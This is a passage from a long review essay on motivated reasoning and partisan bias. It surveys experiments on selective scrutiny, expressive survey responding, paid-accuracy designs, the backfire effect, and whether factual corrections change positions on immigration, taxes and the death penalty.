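The test depends on people's first guesses being the midpoint of what they believe, and a small error there could produce the whole effect. If people thought, on reflection, that there was a 54.5% chance that the truth lay on their party's side of their guess, then people following Bayes' rule would trust congenial messages about 9 percentage points more than uncongenial ones, without any wishful thinking. This could happen if a quick guess leaves out some of what people know and the message prompts them to think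 again.

Thaler finds no sign that people thought longer about messages they liked. They spent an average of 14.6 seconds on congenial messages and 14.8 on uncongenial ones. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because people might recall mostly party-friendly memories in the same 15 seconds. The result was also similar when people's guesses were exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds, which makes lopsided beliefs a less likely explanation.

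Even so, this is the best evidence that partisans' judgments respond to what they would like to be true, and it suggests that the effect is moderate. It also fits Tappin and colleagues' findings. People seem to combine a prior and a stated reliability without much political bias, but to show some bias when they must decide for themselves whether to believe a message. Kahan said to look for bias in roughly this second kind of judgment. He might not accept this evidence, though, because both teams recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In a 2016 essay, he rejected such samples for this kind of research because the workers lean left and the conservatives among them may be unusual.

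### Choosing when to stop reasoning

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) raise a different objection in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* They accept Kahan's definition of motivated reasoning but argue that his explanation of the handgun table does not involve any. In that explanation, a numerate person who dislikes the apparent result does the arithmetic and gets the right answer. The wish for a different result makes the person calculate, but it does not distort the calculation or the weight they give the evidence. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this motivation to reason, as opposed to motivated reasoning.

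Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people often did the arithmetic for the skin cream table, where they had nothing at stake, so the lack of a threat doesn't fully explain why they skipped it for a handgun table that seemed to support their views. The philosopher Neil Levy and others have suggested that numerate people hold back their skills when they see that the correct answer is threatening, but they would have to work out the answer first to see that. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may avoid calculating on political subjects because they fear what they might find. Even then, they say, the wish to avoid an unwelcome answer keeps people from reasoning but doesn't distort the reasoning they do.

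This is a fair criticism of how Kahan defines the bias, but it matters less for the broader question. A person who checks only unwelcome results will end up with too many welcome beliefs, even if they never miscalculate. If a shopkeeper recounts the till only when it comes up short, the remaining errors will mostly be in the shopkeeper's favor. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning already allowed for this, because it placed the bias in the search for evidence. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre mention a related philosophical debate over whether it is irrational to ignore evidence that one could easily obtain. Participants in the handgun experiment could have obtained the evidence with a minute of arithmetic.

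### Could selective scrutiny be rational?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in "Rational Polarization" (2023) that it can be rational to scrutinize evidence against one's view more closely than evidence for it, even when one can predict that this will strengthen the view. On the usual Bayesian account this is impossible, since people who expect a piece of evidence to make them more confident should already be more confident. Dorst thinks this rule fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can reasonably be unsure how to respond to it.

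One of Dorst's illustrations is a word puzzle in which a string such as P_A_ET may or may not have a solution. Someone who thinks of "planet" knows that it does, but someone who thinks of nothing has weaker evidence that it doesn't, because they may have missed the word. Suppose half of all strings have solutions and a person finds 60% of the solutions. A perfect reasoner who finds nothing would lower their confidence that a solution exists from 50% to 29%, and across many strings their average confidence would stay at 50%. But if people can't tell exactly how strong this evidence is, it may be reasonable for them to fall only to 40%, which raises their average confidence to 58%.

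A flaw in a study is obvious once found, but failing to find one proves little. A supporter of the death penalty who looks for flaws mainly in studies that find no deterrent effect will therefore tend to become more confident that there is one. Dorst argues that each search can still be expected to make the person's beliefs more accurate, and that it makes sense to search where one expects to find flaws. This would explain the 1979 results without assuming that supporters wanted to believe in deterrence.

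Dorst's argument works best for people who cannot correct for their own habits. Someone who solves many puzzles and then sees the answers will learn how often they miss a word, and should adjust. In politics people rarely learn what they missed, which helps Dorst's case. But they can notice that they have checked only one side's studies, which gives them a reason to discount their conclusion. Dorst's account also gives no reason to expect Thaler's result, unless people treated each message as a prompt to search their memories in a one-sided way.

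### Trusting people who share one's values

Levy's *Bad Beliefs* (2022) argues that factual beliefs can follow values because people reasonably trust those who share their values. Hardly anyone can check climate science, so nearly everyone has to rely on other people. A sensible person looks for advisers who are both competent and well-meaning, and shared values are some evidence that an adviser means well. A conservative who hears from trusted politicians, broadcasters and friends that scientists exaggerate global warming may be responding reasonably to misleading evidence. Levy mostly blames the information people receive, and concludes that improving it would do more good than teaching them to think critically.

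This explanation fits the HPV vaccine experiment, in which the same arguments had different effects depending on who seemed to be making them. Unlike theories about how people read tables, it also explains how people can hold firm opinions on subjects they have never studied.

But shared values are better evidence of good intentions than of competence. A friend who would never lie about the climate may still know nothing about it. Levy can reply that people judge competence by asking those they already trust, and that nobody can independently check every source. That is true, but it would justify trust in almost any closed circle, even one whose members could easily discover that their sources had often been wrong. People may also choose whom to trust partly because they like what they hear. Thaler's messages came from anonymous sources with no party or track record, and people still trusted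 the congenial messages more. Deference to allies cannot directly explain that difference, although it could easily explain why partisans began with such different beliefs.

### Are left and right equally biased?

Some psychologists have long argued that conservatives think more rigidly than liberals and are therefore more prone to bias. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, found no difference between the two groups' scores on a test of reflection. As Tappin and colleagues describe the experiment, some participants were told that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, which implied that those people were more open-minded. Others were told the opposite. Participants on both left and right thought the test more valid when they were told that their own side scored higher.

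In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in "At Least Bias Is Bipartisan". They measured how strongly people's judgments of information depended on whether it suited their side. The average correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). But most of these experiments varied the result of a study or the party behind a policy, so they cannot separate bias from the effect of prior beliefs. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note that Ditto and colleagues themselves called this problem an "empirical catch-22".

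Researchers from opposing camps then designed a test together. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, listed 44 ways psychologists had measured rigidity but could agree on only one, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A total of 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements, read about university research supporting each one, and rated them again. The statements came in matched pairs. For example, some people read that the economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others read that state economies do better under Republican governors.

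Both sides moved toward the evidence. On a 100-point scale, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points in the first study and conservatives 17.7. In the second study, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. The gap between the two groups was about a tenth of a standard deviation in each study. Bowes and colleagues give a combined figure only half as large, but this is probably too low, because the first study had a larger share of conservatives and both groups moved further in it. People at both political extremes moved slightly less than moderates.

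The team agreed on these numbers but interpreted them differently. Those who expected conservatives to be more rigid could point to a small but consistent difference. Those who expected no difference could point out that the gap was too small to matter in practice, and that it disappeared when the researchers measured conservatism by people's feelings about specific issues. Bowes and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston, and Ditto's meta-analysis, to support the view that overall differences are small or nonexistent.

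The study had no Bayesian benchmark, so a small change in someone's opinion doesn't establish bias. The person may have been stubborn, may have had good reasons for a confident opinion, or, like Kahan's imaginary Ron, may have seen the evidence before.

*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in individuals instead of comparing group averages. German participants judged whether 20 factual statements were true or false. The correct answer suited the left for some statements, such as that Arctic summer sea ice covered about a third more area in 1980, and the right for others, such as that an electric car takes more energy to build than a conventional one. A person's bias score was the difference between their accuracy on the two kinds of statement. This method borrows from signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell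 true from false separately from any tendency to favor one kind of answer.

In the larger of two samples, with 1,359 people, the average score leaned left on climate and energy and right on migration and security. The average depends on how hard the statements were, so it does not show that Germans are biased to the left on one subject and to the right on the other. In the first sample, people answered about 76% of the security statements correctly when the correct answer suited the right, and 52% when it suited the left. That gap could reflect bias, or the statements that suited the right could just have been easier.

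Comparisons between individuals avoid this problem because everyone judged the same statements. People who leaned one way on climate tended to lean the same way on security, with a correlation of 0.35. The strength of the bias had little consistent connection with education or political knowledge. Stolp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot show why people made these errors. For example, people who follow left-leaning news would probably know more of the facts that suit the left.

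The German data also help separate the influence of values from that of party, because Germany has several large parties, so people with similar values often support different ones. Five measures of political values explained about 44% of the variation in bias scores, and adding party identification explained only 2 percentage points more, which seems to favor values over party loyalty. But one of the value questions asked whether people worry that more and more foreigners are coming into the country, and half of the factual statements concerned migration and security, so the researchers may partly have measured the same attitude twice.

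## Do people believe the partisan claims they give in surveys?

Most of the evidence so far comes from questionnaires, and people can give answers they don't believe. Expressive responding means giving such an answer to show support for one's own side. If it is common, surveys exaggerate how far factual beliefs follow values.

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) gives a typical example. Between 1980 and 1988, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan, American unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5%. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Many of the other strong Democrats may have been misinformed, but some may have known the truth and not wanted to give Reagan credit for it.

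### Paying for the right answer

Researchers usually test for insincerity by offering some respondents, chosen at random, money for each correct answer. Anyone in this group who knows the truth but gives their party's answer loses money. If the gap between the parties is smaller in this group, some of the unpaid answers were not people's best guesses.

Prior and colleagues paid some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer in two nationally representative surveys, in 2004 and 2008. The surveys asked ten questions in all, on matters such as the unemployment rate and the share of Americans without health insurance. George W. Bush was president, so an error was usually congenial if a Republican made conditions look better than they were, or if a Democrat made them look worse. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial ones, a difference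 of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the difference was 6.1 points. Payment therefore removed almost half of the bias, although the margin of error on that 5.4-point drop was about 5 points.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, got a similar result with smaller sums, using questions about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their first experiment used a lottery, in which a correct answer was worth about 17 cents on average, according to a review by Bullock and Lenz (2019), *Partisan Bias in Surveys*. In the second experiment, a correct answer earned between 10 cents and $1. Payment cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half.

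These amounts can change people's answers because people may place little value on giving their party's answer. Suppose someone thinks the party's answer has a 40% chance of being right and another answer has a 60% chance. At $1 per correct answer, giving the party's answer costs them 20 cents on average. If they switch, supporting the party was worth less than 20 cents to them.

Bullock and colleagues also paid some participants a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the partisan gap shrank further. People who doubt their best guess can earn more by admitting they don't know, so many of the partisan answers probably came from people who knew they were guessing.

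In 2008 Prior and colleagues also told some participants, who received no money, that it was "really important" to answer accurately. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for those who were paid and 9.9 for those who got neither the money nor the request. A person determined to lie for their party could have ignored the request without losing anything. So many people had probably given the first answer that suited their party, and thought harder when asked to.

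Among people who got neither money nor the request, those who knew more about politics gave more biased answers, but either incentive removed this pattern. This suggests that well-informed people look more polarized in surveys partly because they know better which answers make their side look good.

### Studies that find mostly sincere answers

Other experiments have found much less insincerity, especially about rumors. In *Telling The Truth About Believing The Lies?*, Berinsky (2018) tried several ways to discourage expressive answers about the rumor that Barack Obama is a Muslim, which was popular among Republicans, and the rumor that members of the federal government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance, which was popular among Democrats. None of the experiments had a detectable effect on how many people endorsed the rumors.

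In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether people who endorsed the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election believed it. They encouraged people to be honest, gave them other ways to express their feelings, and let them bet on predictions that followed from the claim. They also used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell whether they accept a particular one. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, though only about half of them were confident it was true.

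In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let participants look for information before each question. Paying participants for correct answers narrowed the factual gap between the parties "only modestly" and did not change which sources they chose. Those choices matched the same people's web browsing outside the survey, where they had no reason to impress a researcher.

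*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* used the same design in July 2020 with 1,447 Democrats and Republicans. Participants chose one of five news reports, read it and answered a question about its subject. On questions about COVID-19, an offer of 25 cents per correct answer raised accuracy by 1 percentage point and an offer of $1 raised it by 3. Without payment, the average gap between the parties was 29 points. On other subjects, such as immigration and climate change, accuracy rose by 5 points with the smaller payment and 4 with the larger one. Participants had just read a report from a source they had chosen, so many of them probably believed their wrong answers.

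Recent work by the political scientist Matthew Graham also suggests that partisans believe what they say about the economy and aren't just cheering for their own side. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes how Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict upcoming official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation. Republicans' forecasts were more optimistic than Democrats' by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 with $2 for a correct forecast, a drop that could easily be chance. Paid participants spent more time and looked up more information, but they gave much the same reasons for their forecasts as everyone else.

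Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalyzed data from 44 American studies with 242 questions. On average, Democrats and Republicans differed by about 19% of the answer scale under ordinary conditions and by about 14% when researchers used payment or another method to discourage expressive answers, a reduction of about a quarter. Payment worked best, removing about a third of the gap, while simple requests for honesty did much less than in Prior and colleagues' survey. Strong partisans and educated people were no more prone to expressive responding than others, which counts against the idea that such responding explains why better-informed people look more polarized.

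### The inauguration photographs

The clearest evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from a study that did not pay people for correct answers. In 2017 the new Trump administration claimed that his inauguration had drawn a record crowd, although photographs showed a much larger one at Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed people photographs of the two crowds and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the one with obviously fewer people, compared with 4% of Democrats.

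Honest error doesn't explain this difference well, because Republicans and Democrats were looking at the same two pictures. Some people answer any survey carelessly, as the Democrats' 4% suggests. Subtracting that 4% from the Republicans' 15% leaves perhaps one Republican in nine who gave a wrong answer for political reasons. The other 85% of Republicans answered correctly, even though this meant contradicting their own president.

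In *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, Robert Ross and Neil Levy repeated Schaffner and Luks's study more than two years later and found the same effect, but a smaller one. Unlike Schaffner and Luks, they had registered their plan in advance. PsyPost (2024) points out that the replication focused on Republicans, so it could not show whether Democrats do the same. It also mentions a study of Trump supporters in Florida who criticized voting by mail and kept doing it, but misreported how they had voted. In that study, too, the researchers could compare people's answers with evidence from outside the survey.

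Both studies depend on unusual circumstances, since researchers can rarely show people the answer to a question before asking it, and few political beliefs leave an official record. The studies show that some partisans knowingly give false answers, but not how many do so when asked about the deterrent effect of executions or the causes of climate change.

### What payment cannot show

A smaller gap under payment does not prove that anyone was lying, and a gap that remains does not prove that people hold firm beliefs. Bullock and Lenz distinguish several ways of arriving at a partisan answer. In this table, a Republican wrongly says that unemployment rose under Obama:

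| What the person does | Likely effect of payment |
|---|---|
| Knows that it fell, but says it rose to make Obama look bad | Gives the true answer |
| Isn't sure, and recalls only bad news from the Obama years | May search their memory more fairly |
| Knows nothing about it, and guesses that things went badly because Obama was a Democrat | None, because this is their best guess |
| Firmly believes that it rose | None |

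Only the first person is insincere. The second is using a form of motivated reasoning, which Prior and colleagues call congenial inference, and may reason the same way when deciding how to vote. Researchers usually can't distinguish these two people with payment experiments, although Khanna and Sood (2017) found that some people who misreport a table like Kahan's have read it correctly. The third person had no belief about unemployment until the researcher asked for one, so even a paid survey can exaggerate how much people disagree.

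Payment can also make people more accurate without making them more honest. They may look up the answer, or give the one they expect the researcher to count as correct. Someone who thinks official statistics are faked can still give the official number to earn the dollar. Graham's forecasts avoid most of this problem because nobody knew the answers yet, but forecasts can't be used for most disputes about the past.

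The payments might also be too small to overcome strong loyalty. If so, the reduction of about a quarter is an underestimate. But quadrupling the payment made little difference in the 2020 study, so there is no sign yet that a few more dollars would close the gap.

### Beliefs that work as signals

So far, the two options have been that people believe a claim or that they merely say it. Some philosophers think many political beliefs are neither simple reports about the world nor lies.

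In "Beliefs as Signals" (2017), Eric Funkhouser argues that some beliefs serve to show other people what kind of person the believer is. Such a belief can be entirely sincere, and sincerity helps it work as a signal because a conviction is hard to fake among friends for years. A claim that outsiders find absurd may even be a better sign of loyalty than a plausible one, since people could accept the plausible one just because of the evidence. This is close to Kahan's incentive argument, and it means that someone who refuses a dollar to change their answer may still hold the belief for social reasons.

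In "Religious credence is not factual belief" (2014), Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual belief from what he calls "credence". He argues that a factual belief guides a person's actions in every setting, informs their other thinking and tends to give way to contrary evidence. A credence, in his sense, guides action mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and can survive contrary evidence. (Other philosophers use the word for a degree of confidence.) Van Leeuwen developed the distinction for religion, but it suggests testing political claims too, by checking whether people act on them when no one from their group is watching and a mistake would harm them.

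Kahan has described people who seem to act against their stated beliefs. One is a Pakistani-born doctor, from a set of interviews by other researchers, who rejects human evolution as a Muslim but relies on evolutionary science in medicine. Another is the "Kentucky farmer", more a type than a particular man, who says that climate change isn't happening but changes how he farms to prepare for it. Kahan does not think they are lying or confused. In his view, the doctor's rejection of evolution is part of being a good member of a religious community, his acceptance of it is part of being a good doctor, and the two don't conflict because they serve different purposes.

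The cases are suggestive, but they have simpler explanations. A doctor can accept that bacteria evolve resistance to drugs and still deny that humans descend from other animals. A farmer can respond to drier summers without accepting that people caused them. To show that someone both accepts and rejects the same claim, a researcher would have to ask about exactly that claim in both settings.

A wording experiment in a 2012 American survey comes closer to this. About half of participants agreed that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. When the statement began with "according to the theory of evolution", nearly three quarters agreed. Many people who deny human evolution therefore know what the theory says, and teaching it to them again would not change their answer. But knowing what a theory says is different from relying on it, so the experiment doesn't confirm Kahan's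 account either.

### What would change people's minds

If a wrong answer is a sincere mistake, evidence from a source the person trusts can correct it. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* draws this conclusion for COVID-19. Because people avoided health experts when they had a choice, the paper suggests delivering health messages through local health authorities and people's own doctors, or during broadcasts of major sporting events.

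If people give an answer deliberately to show support, more evidence won't change it. A Trump supporter who could already see which crowd was larger would have learned nothing from another photograph. People stop giving such an answer when it no longer shows loyalty, for example because their own leaders have taken the other position or the dispute has been forgotten. Ross and Levy found a smaller effect two years later, which fits this explanation, although other differences between the samples could also explain it.

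A sincere belief that marks group membership, as in Funkhouser's account, is harder to change. The person really is mistaken, so evidence is relevant, but they may lose their friends' respect if they accept it. The geoengineering experiment suggests that people judge the same evidence more evenly when it no longer seems to favor one side's politics.

Some political scientists have welcomed signs that survey respondents are insincere as good news for democracy, because people who know the facts can use them when they vote. *Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman) questions this view. A person who says an election was stolen without believing it has put loyalty ahead of the facts, and may do so again when voting or in a crowd.

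## Does correcting the facts change moral and political positions?

If most people sincerely believe the factual claims they make in surveys, good evidence could correct their false beliefs, but it might not change their politics. An American who wants less immigration and thinks a third of the population was born abroad might accept that the real share is less than half that and still want less immigration. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a correction changes the factual belief and whether it changes the position that seemed to depend on it.

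### The backfire effect

During the 2010s many researchers and journalists thought that correcting people could make them more wrong. The idea came from "When Corrections Fail", a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and added a correction to some copies. One article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. The correction described an official report that had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not. In another article, President Bush said that tax cuts had increased government revenue. About a third of conservatives agreed when the article had no correction, and about two thirds agreed when it had one. Nyhan and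 Reifler called this the backfire effect.

The evidence that corrections backfire was thin from the start. The first experiment had 130 students, only some of them conservative. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq correction with new students, it generally made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. A correction aimed at liberals, about Bush's stem cell research policy, failed to persuade them but did not backfire.

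Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues on which backfire seemed most likely, but no correction produced it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

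In an early draft, Wood and Porter did find backfire on one of the first 36 issues, the Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when they asked a simpler question (Poynter, 2016). The original survey question asked whether Iraq had the weapons but managed to hide or destroy them just before American troops arrived. Someone who already believed in the weapons, and then learned that inspectors had found none, might reasonably conclude that Iraq had hidden them.

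Nyhan now largely agrees with the critics. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he says that other researchers and the media exaggerated how general the original finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, likewise calls backfire effects "fairly rare".

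Corrections also work outside the United States. In 2021 Porter and Wood reported that fact-checks tested in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom reduced false beliefs by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. Van der Linden and colleagues cite one study in which some of the benefit lasted up to two years. More often the benefit fades, because people forget the correction or forget that its source was credible. People who believe a false claim also tend to avoid corrections of it, but this doesn't show up in experiments where participants can't choose whether to see the correction.

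People generally accept a correction when they read one. Political misperceptions last because people read few corrections, remember them badly, and go back to politicians and news outlets that repeat the original claim.

### Accurate beliefs, unchanged positions

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood tested corrections of two claims by Donald Trump. At the Republican convention, he suggested that crime was rising sharply, which they corrected with FBI figures showing a long decline. In a debate with Hillary Clinton, he said that jobs were leaving Ohio and Michigan, which they corrected with official employment data. Participants who saw the corrections had more accurate beliefs afterwards, even if they supported Trump, but their opinion of him hardly changed.

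Trump's supporters could have been reasonable to react this way. Many of them already knew that he exaggerated, so one more example told them little about him. If a voter's opinion of a candidate depends equally on ten subjects, a correction that lowers the candidate's rating on crime by ten points should lower the overall rating by only one. An experiment with 750 people in each group would probably detect a seven-point change in the share who support a candidate but usually miss a one-point change. So these results rule out large effects on attitudes better than they rule out small ones.

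The research on immigration is harder to explain in this way, because people often mention the number of immigrants when they explain their position. Americans greatly overestimate that number, and those who give higher estimates tend to be more hostile to immigration. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, reported in a 2019 paper, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told some participants the correct figure. Those participants lowered their estimates, but their views on immigration barely changed, even when the researchers explicitly told them that their guess was wrong. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that hostility to immigration may lead people to inflate their estimates, rather than the reverse.

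During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera and three other economists showed some of their 2,480 participants misleading claims that the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen, had made about immigrants. The claims made people more likely to say they would vote for her. Here too, adding the official figures corrected people's beliefs but did not undo the gain in support. Even people who read only the official figures were no less likely to support Le Pen than people who read nothing. The economists suspected that any text about immigration, accurate or not, reminded voters of a subject on which many of them agreed with her.

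Misinformation follows a similar pattern. Van der Linden and colleagues report that it typically has very large effects on beliefs, but only modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. If a false claim can change beliefs this way, it is not surprising that correcting the claim also has little effect on attitudes and intentions.

### When facts do change support for a policy

In some experiments, though, new facts changed people's positions. Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal (2020) gave Americans five statistics about immigrants, including their unemployment rate, how many were in prison and how many could not speak English. Participants' attitudes toward legal immigrants improved, mostly among Republicans and others who had started out more negative, and the improvement was still present a month later. Opponents of immigration may care more about whether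 immigrants work and obey the law than about how many there are.

In a 2015 study of about 4,000 Americans, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues found that information about income inequality made people more concerned about it but barely affected which taxes they wanted. The exception was the estate tax. Support for it doubled when people learned that only a tiny share of families ever pay it. Many opponents had probably thought it would fall on families like their own, and few probably had another strong reason to oppose it.

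A paper published in June 2026, *When and why causal beliefs predict policy support*, offers a general explanation for such mixed results. It argues that a belief about what causes a problem affects support for a policy only if the belief is specific and matches what the policy does. To take a hypothetical example, someone could believe that people's surroundings influence what they eat without a view on portion sizes. But someone who believes that large portions make people overeat has a reason to support limiting them. Across six studies with 10,728 participants, specific, matching beliefs affected policy support, while general or unrelated ones did not. This seems to be because people with a matching belief expect the policy to work.

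This rule helps identify which corrections might matter, but it applies only to people who judge a policy by whether it will work. Someone who thinks a tax is theft may not care how well it reduces obesity.

Experience of a policy can also change views that a written correction does not. Carattini, Dur and List, in *Policy Evaluation and the Causal Analysis of Public Support*, cite evidence that voters who have lived under a policy sometimes correct their mistaken expectations and become more supportive. In Stockholm, for example, most residents opposed a charge for driving into the city center until a seven-month trial in 2006, during which traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. A narrow majority then voted to keep the charge. But some residents may have changed their minds because they had got used to the charge, or found it less trouble than they had feared, rather than because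 they had learned anything about its effect on traffic.

### Justice Marshall's conjecture

The longest-running test of whether facts change a moral position concerns the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment. He thought that if fully informed, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". He expected information to have little effect on people who support executions as retribution, believing that murderers deserve to die whatever good or harm executing them does. Researchers call these claims the Marshall hypotheses.

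*Executing the Innocent*, by Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, reviews the early tests of whether information changes people's views on the death penalty. In 1976 Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar gave 181 residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. One argued that the death penalty does not deter crime, one that it is discriminatory and cruel, and one made both arguments, while the fourth was about something else. Support fell substantially among people who read the critical essays, though most of them did not come to oppose the death penalty. The most dramatic result in this literature comes from a 1981 Canadian study of 39 students, who read a longer essay and further material in the library, then discussed it in groups. About half had supported the death penalty beforehand, but only 24% did afterwards.

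Later studies found smaller changes. In the late 1980s, 190 students in Alabama took a 40-hour course on the death penalty over four weeks. Support declined modestly, and most still favored the death penalty at the end. Robert Bohm, who led the research, later followed up some of the students and found that their opinions had mostly returned to where they started within two or three years. *Does depth of information matter?* (Harmon, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared students in a semester-long course with others who had a single week on the subject or none, 168 students in all. The long course did more to increase both knowledge of the death penalty and opposition to it.

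These courses are weak evidence, even though they provide far more information than an essay. Students choose their courses, and those who sign up for a semester on the death penalty may be unusually willing to reconsider it. They may also work out what the teacher thinks and feel pressure to agree. A follow-up years later avoids some of this pressure, so the Alabama students' return to their earlier opinions is some evidence against Marshall's claim.

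Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, object that earlier researchers assumed there was one objective set of facts to teach. Most of the essays and courses presented mainly the case against the death penalty. If supporters changed their minds after reading only one side, that shows they were open to persuasion, but not that a fully informed public would agree with Marshall.

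### If executions did not deter murder

Marshall's exception covered many people. For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, of whom 58.8% favored the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. Most people on both sides said they would keep their position even if they were wrong about deterrence, and only the undecided differed much. People also tended to endorse every reason offered for their position. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the positions did not come from these reasons, and might instead be an emotional expression of how people saw themselves ideologically. In *Hardening of the Attitudes*, Gross and Ellsworth (1994) reviewed further research and found that facts about deterrence and discrimination were generally irrelevant to people's attitudes, and that people knew this.

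When people are asked whether they would change their minds, their answers may reflect a wish to seem consistent as much as anything else. Watamura, Ioku and Mukai (2023), in *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists*, point out that someone who has just given retribution as their reason would look inconsistent if they then said that deterrence mattered. Someone who has just given deterrence as their reason is under pressure to say that it does.

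People aren't stubborn on every question of this kind, however. In a Harris Poll from December 2003, described in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* (2025), 69% of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 37% said they would still support it if they believed that "quite a substantial number" of innocent people were convicted of murder. Evidently, some supporters who wouldn't change their position because of a finding about deterrence would change it because of mistaken convictions.

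Stevenson's account of moral argument implies this, since he held that attitudes determine which facts are relevant. Clarke and colleagues make the point about retribution. A person who thinks murderers deserve death can be indifferent to the crime rate but not to whether the prisoner is a murderer, because their view depends on the people the state executes being guilty. In an early example, Michigan abolished the death penalty for murder in 1846, partly out of revulsion at the case of Patrick Fitzpatrick. The authorities in neighboring Ontario had hanged him for rape, and another man confessed three years later.

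### Innocence compared with deterrence

Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned 320 criminal justice students in Michigan to read one of three essays, each taking about ten minutes. Before and after reading, students rated their position on the death penalty from 1 (very strongly in favor) to 7 (very strongly opposed).

| Subject of the essay | Students | Average before | Average after | Change |
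|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why societies punish criminals | 103 | 3.36 | 3.42 | 0.06 |
| Lack of evidence that executions deter crime | 110 | 3.16 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| Innocent people sentenced to death | 107 | 3.53 | 4.07 | 0.54 |

Among students who read about innocence, the share in favor of the death penalty fell from 55% to 46%. It stayed at 65% among those who read the general essay. Most students who changed their answer moved only one step along the scale.

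Clarke and colleagues conclude that the innocence essay had an effect and the deterrence essay did not, although their averages suggest a smaller contrast. They compared the groups' positions after reading and found no difference between the deterrence group and the group that read the general essay, but the deterrence group had started out more in favor of the death penalty. The deterrence essay had about two thirds of the effect of the innocence essay when measured by how far each group moved, allowing for the slight movement in the general group. The study also did not separate students who believed in retribution from the others, so it cannot show that the innocence essay moves retributivists in particular.

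Lambert and Clarke (2001), in *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty*, found a sharper difference among 730 students at a Michigan university. The innocence essay slightly reduced support, while the deterrence essay had no statistically significant effect. This is only partly new evidence, since the two papers seem to come from the same research project and probably share some participants. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* reported the opposite pattern. Among 122 students in death penalty classes, learning about cost, deterrence and the race of victims predicted a change of opinion, but learning about innocence did not. However, this study did not randomly assign what each student learned.

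The best test of Marshall's exception comes from Japan. Watamura and colleagues asked 8,000 people about the death penalty and found that 44.5% supported it as retribution, 26.8% as a deterrent and 12% for some other reason. They waited two weeks, so that participants would be less likely to be thinking of their earlier answers, and then recruited supporters from this pool for four preregistered experiments.

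An essay arguing that executions do not deter crime had no detectable effect on how strongly retributivists or other supporters favored the death penalty. A story about an innocent man who spent nine years in prison reduced support by about the same amount in both groups. Retributivists favored the death penalty more strongly than other supporters, but they were not noticeably harder to persuade. The analysis of the deterrence essay included only 236 people, so it could have missed a small effect. Readers may also have been right to resist the essay's claim that executions do not deter crime, because the National Research Council found that the research could not establish whether they do.

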